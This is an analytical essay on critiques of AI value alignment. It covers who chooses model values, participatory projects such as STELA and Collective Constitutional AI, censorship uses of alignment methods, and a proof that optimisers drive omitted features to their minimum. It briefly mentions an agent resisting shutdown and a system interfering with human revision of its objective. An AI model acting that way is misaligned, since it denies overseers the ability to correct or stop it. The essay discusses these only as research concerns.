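Birhane and colleagues do not discuss value alignment, so people who use the study against alignment are drawing an inference. They argue, roughly, that alignment research is a branch of machine learning, with the same employers, conferences and methods, so alignment researchers will tend to prize performance and scale and treat them as neutral, as other machine learning researchers do. "Aligned" would then come to mean a high average score on a test that somebody else designed.

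Part of this also holds for alignment research. The problem with averages, for example, applies directly to the pooled ratings in RLHF. The finding about harm does not apply, because alignment researchers commonly cite preventing harm as the reason for their work. Checking the rest requires reading alignment papers, as Smart and colleagues did in their 2026 review. Birhane is one of the reviewers, and they cite her earlier study in arguing that value alignment is inseparable from society.

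The reviewers built their sample from four papers that each had more than 1,000 citations. Two came from Anthropic, and one was the InstructGPT paper. The reviewers searched for work on value alignment that cites these papers and found 576 results. They ranked the results by citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two reviewers then read each paper with a list of 13 questions.

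Besides the missing definitions (79% of papers) and the unnamed groups (91%), the review found that 90% of the papers treat values as something researchers can measure. Just over half treat values as fixed, and only 9% base them on principles rather than preferences. Most (87%) maximise utility, a single number for how good an outcome is. The reviewers don't find this surprising, since RLHF works by maximising a reward.

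Papers that do use human raters often give little information about them. When a paper gives the number of raters, it is usually below 100, although one project recruited 13,000. It is unclear how many papers omit the number, because Smart and colleagues give conflicting figures. They report that 29 of the 94 papers include it, but also that 77% of the papers with human raters do not, which would leave at most 22 that do.

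The reviewers' agreement figures also need careful reading. The text gives average agreement as around 85%, but the 15 figures in the accompanying table average about 70%. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 0.30 on whether it states whose values it means. Kappa can be low despite strong agreement when nearly all papers fall into one category, as they do here, so the second result is probably more reliable than it looks. The reviewers say they are not offering an objective survey.

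Some alignment researchers openly postpone the normative question. In a 2023 paper quoted in the review, Burns and colleagues write that there is "No need to solve human values" before making a very capable model safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Someone can argue for that position, but counting missing definitions cannot distinguish it from a failure to notice the question.

The review's most direct evidence about power concerns Anthropic. The company proposed that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the reviewed papers either train and test on Anthropic's data or adopt those three words as their guiding values. One company's choice has become a default for researchers elsewhere, though nobody forced them to adopt it. The review probably exaggerates how common this is, because two of its four starting papers are Anthropic's and researchers who cite a paper are more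 likely to use its ideas. Still, this is a clearer case of private influence over values than anything in the 100 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

Smart and colleagues also describe a move towards "alignment without humans", in which a model replaces human raters because people are slow, expensive or inconsistent, as in Anthropic's constitutional method. Some researchers in the field share the worry about who chooses the values. Poddar and colleagues, whose paper is in the sample, complain that current RLHF relies on values chosen by "a small set of AI researchers" and assumes that all users share them.

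## Can alignment answer the critique?

Defenders of alignment can reply in two main ways. They can argue that somebody has to solve the technical problem no matter who chooses the values, so people should keep it separate from disputes about bias and power. Or they can concede that too few people choose the values and propose including more people in the choice.

### Should safety and bias share a name?

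The case for treating these problems separately came up in March 2024, when a committee advising the White House was discussing what "AI safety" should cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing this and making banks' AI systems lend fairly need different names because the risks are different. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said people should name their exact concern, such as deepfakes. The argument also applies to alignment, since testing whether a loan model treats Black and white applicants alike won't show whether a software agent would resist being switched off.

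Albergotti adds a political reason. If one label covers both bioweapons and the ethnic mix of generated images, people who dislike rules about the images may turn against the work on bioweapons.

Nelson replied that safety work was broad from the start. In her account, academic researchers were the first to work on the safety of algorithms, followed by companies' trust and safety teams, and the British government narrowed the idea in 2023 when it announced an institute for technical risks from future systems. Albergotti remembers a small group worried about catastrophe using the term "AI safety", while people who studied bias considered their own work a different field. Nelson may be right about the work and Albergotti about the label, but neither history settles how people should divide the problems now. Yudkowsky also guesses that critics broaden the term to end work against extinction.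 His guess doesn't fit Lazar and Nelson, who asked to add to the list of risks.

Separate names are compatible with the critique. A bank can have separate teams for fraud and fair lending, and its customers can still ask who runs the bank.

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, argues in the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety* that alignment alone would not solve the social problem. If AI systems reliably did what their users wanted, everyone would suddenly be far more capable, and people could exploit gaps in laws and norms that nobody is clever enough to exploit today. If the systems obeyed their developers instead, power would become extremely concentrated. Krueger gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, waking up a million times smarter.

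Krueger thinks partial progress in alignment could make the world more dangerous for a while, a problem he calls the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to release a system so badly aligned that it is useless, but as alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy. Its owner then keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk. He imagines a system that earns a billion dollars but has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, yet the owner's chance of dying is only one in a million. Krueger wants more technical work that supports governance, and he says safety researchers barely understand the AI ethics community, which has expertise they need. He also thinks people may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time, which is close to the position of critics who want to build less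 of it.

### Objectives, information and principals

LaCroix argues that the technical and normative questions together miss much of the problem. He starts from the economics of delegation, in which a principal, such as a homeowner, hires an agent, such as a builder. The builder may follow the wrong plan, the owner may be unable to see whether the wiring behind the wall is safe, or the owner and a tenant may want different houses.

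LaCroix calls the corresponding dimensions for AI the objectives, information and principals axes. The objectives axis is about how well a system's formal goal matches what people want from it, the information axis about how well people can observe and check the system, and the principals axis about whose goals count.

His main example is predictive policing. Developers want to forecast crime but train their systems on arrest data, which partly record where the police have been. Guided by the forecasts, police send more officers to the same districts and make more arrests there, and the new data seem to confirm the forecasts. This is a failure on the objectives axis. It persists partly because the residents, who know the districts best, have little access to the system or chance to correct it. The residents may also want something different from what the police want.

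LaCroix places both the technical and the normative question on the objectives axis. If he is right, a developer could answer both perfectly and still leave the residents unable to check the system or contest its use. But that conclusion depends on defining the questions narrowly, and Gabriel's normative question already includes who may decide. LaCroix also puts the problem of supervising very complex systems on the information axis, although many alignment researchers spend their time on that problem.

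LaCroix's account partly supports the defenders, because he says that misalignment can arise on any axis independently, which suggests that researchers can make progress on one at a time. But progress on one axis can set back another. Consulting more groups, for instance, makes it harder to write down a single objective. LaCroix expects such conflicts to grow as systems become more general and more people use them. He contrasts chatbots with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has a narrow goal that few people disagree about.

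### The same methods in a censor's hands

The same training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can make it refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) calls alignment methods "purpose-agnostic" and traces how governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation.

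They find examples at every stage of development. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of the training data. For later in training, China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers can also change how a finished model behaves through its system prompt, the hidden instructions it receives before each conversation. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's model, Grok, and the politics of its answers soon shifted, apparently because of changes to this prompt. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

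These cases support the claim that the technical question is separable, since the same methods can serve opposite values. But they also make the claim less reassuring, because the better the methods work, the more it matters who controls them. The methods also aren't necessarily neutral, since RLHF can exclude minority preferences no matter who runs it.

It is less clear how much alignment research has helped censors so far. Keyword lists and hidden instructions are simple tools, and a government can also ban a model outright, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Grok's praise of Hitler suggests that crude methods are hard to control, even for the person giving the orders. More precise methods would presumably help censors more, but that is a prediction about future misuse.

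Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue because badly aligned models have already been linked to suicides and could help criminals. They propose tests for political bias and suppressed information that outsiders could run without the developer's cooperation, along with more competition between developers and better public awareness. Competition helps people who are free to switch models, but it does little for those whose government allows only approved ones.

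### Letting more people write the rules

If control over the methods matters so much, the obvious remedy is to share it. Google DeepMind tried a version of this in its STELA project. Gabriel worked on it, as did Mohamed and Isaac, who had written *Decolonial AI* with Png, so some of the people who had asked whose values count also tried to answer the question.

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, two each for women, Latino participants, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants discussed sample conversations with a chatbot. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot tells them that after five years in industry they are "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't judge. Two of the researchers turned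 comments like this into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

The team then sorted these rules by theme, along with the rules that developers had written for three AI models. Impartiality made up 21% of the themes in the STELA rules, compared with 4% for DeepMind's own Sparrow and none for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Avoiding harm made up 11% of the themes in the STELA rules, compared with between 30% and 73% in the developers' rules. This low share is striking because the sample conversations dealt with hateful or toxic speech. The participants produced no rules about human rights or extinction, but little in the samples would have prompted them to bring these up.

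Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on rules from the public. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, the sets of rules used in training, with one constitution from the public and the other from Anthropic.

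About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, though the public one put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models scored almost the same on language and mathematics. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, but Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences as relatively small. Its match with Americans' political opinions was two to three percentage points lower across the whole spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

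### Who is still in charge, and who gets outvoted?

Both projects left important choices with the company. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, audience members pointed out that a leading developer had run STELA and that its researchers, not the communities, had written the rules. The speakers acknowledged concerns about private companies leading democratic projects at all.

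In the Anthropic experiment, Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, wrote the first 21 statements and decided how many ideas to keep. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution could not give the model the means to do so. That was reasonable, but it shows that participants could only choose rules for a product whose basic design was already fixed. The researchers also left the model to handle conflicts between principles. Setting such priorities is one of the most important normative choices in training. OpenAI's researchers, for example, told raters whether to put helpfulness or harmlessness first.

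Another objection is that consensus favours majorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the Anthropic process as a kind of majority rule. The researchers had tried to avoid this by using voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups, then scoring each statement by multiplying the shares of each group that agreed with it. Roughly speaking, a statement needed a score of 0.723 to get in.

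Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. Two statements could have the same overall support and different results:

| Support in the larger group | Support in the smaller group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74, included |
| 95% | 68% | 86% | 0.65, excluded |

The smaller group therefore has more protection than in a simple vote. But the method protects only groups that the sorting picks out. If 50 of 1,000 participants use wheelchairs and all 50 reject a rule that everyone else supports, the rule still passes easily when they are spread evenly across the two opinion groups, because its score is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. A rule that matters greatly to a few people can also fail because most others don't care about it. So the objection still holds, although "majority rule" is too simple a description of the method.

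### What force does public input have in 2026?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone on its staff can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one input, alongside problems found in testing and the needs of new products.

The company has also asked the public directly, because it holds that nobody should decide alone how an AI should ideally behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four answers to each of several contested prompts, and their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying the Model Spec. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposals. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and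 set aside the rest. The researchers did not check the final proposals with the participants.

OpenAI says a change is less likely to succeed the higher the rule stands in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The public therefore has the best chance of changing defaults, many of which users can already override, and the least chance of changing the fixed limits. People who judge one answer at a time may not consider, for example, how a permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. This gives OpenAI a reason for caution, but OpenAI also decides when that reason applies.

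According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the constitution is the "final authority" on the company's vision for its model. The January 2026 version, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that the outside experts came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Anthropic has also consulted far more people than took part in its 2023 experiment. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* mentions asking 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, though this is different from giving them a vote on the rules.

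*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, summarizes the constitution's answer to who decides as "Anthropic decides". It adds that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them. That is a real risk, but a vaguer document would leave even more to the company's private judgement and give outsiders less to argue with. An article in Lawfare leaves open the more practical question of whether outside examiners will ever have meaningful authority to amend the text. For now, public input at both companies is advisory.

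### The person left out of the objective

A result from technical alignment research gives the critics some unexpected support. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine someone who values several features of the world but can describe only some of them to an AI system. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the system can increase one feature only by reducing another. They prove that if the system settles into a final state, every feature missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the system could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective, so it would not yet have settled.

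Their example is a website that recommends posts. Its designers measure advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. Optimising the two measured features improves things overall at first, then makes them worse.

At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell replaced the features with people. Suppose three people each have 4 units of some resource. An optimiser counts only the first two, weights them equally and can move units freely. It leaves the first two with 6 units each and the third with none, so she loses what she already had rather than only missing out on gains. The total is still 12 units, but if each person's benefit is the square root of their units, the combined benefit falls from 6 to about 4.9.

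Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that under further conditions optimisation can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the third person can lose only what she has. If the optimiser could also run up debts in her name, she might lose more.

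Real systems meet these assumptions only partly. Developers revise objectives and stop training before a model has maximised its reward. Valenzuela and Harding report that some of the audience also doubted that the features are independent. For example, if the third person grows the food that the other two eat, the optimiser has to leave her enough to keep farming. But this protects her only as far as she is useful to them, and the people a system ignores are often those its owners don't need.

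Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two repairs. The first forbids the system from changing anything outside its objective, so the third person keeps her 4 units. This is hard to do when the designer can't list everything that needs protecting. The second lets a human revise the objective at regular intervals. They show that this can guarantee improvement if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for the human to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

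In the version with three people, the outcome depends on who can revise the objective. If only the first two can, they have no selfish reason to change it once they have 6 units each. Asking the third person for her opinion helps her only if the other two choose to act on it. To protect herself, she needs the power to change the objective or switch the system off.
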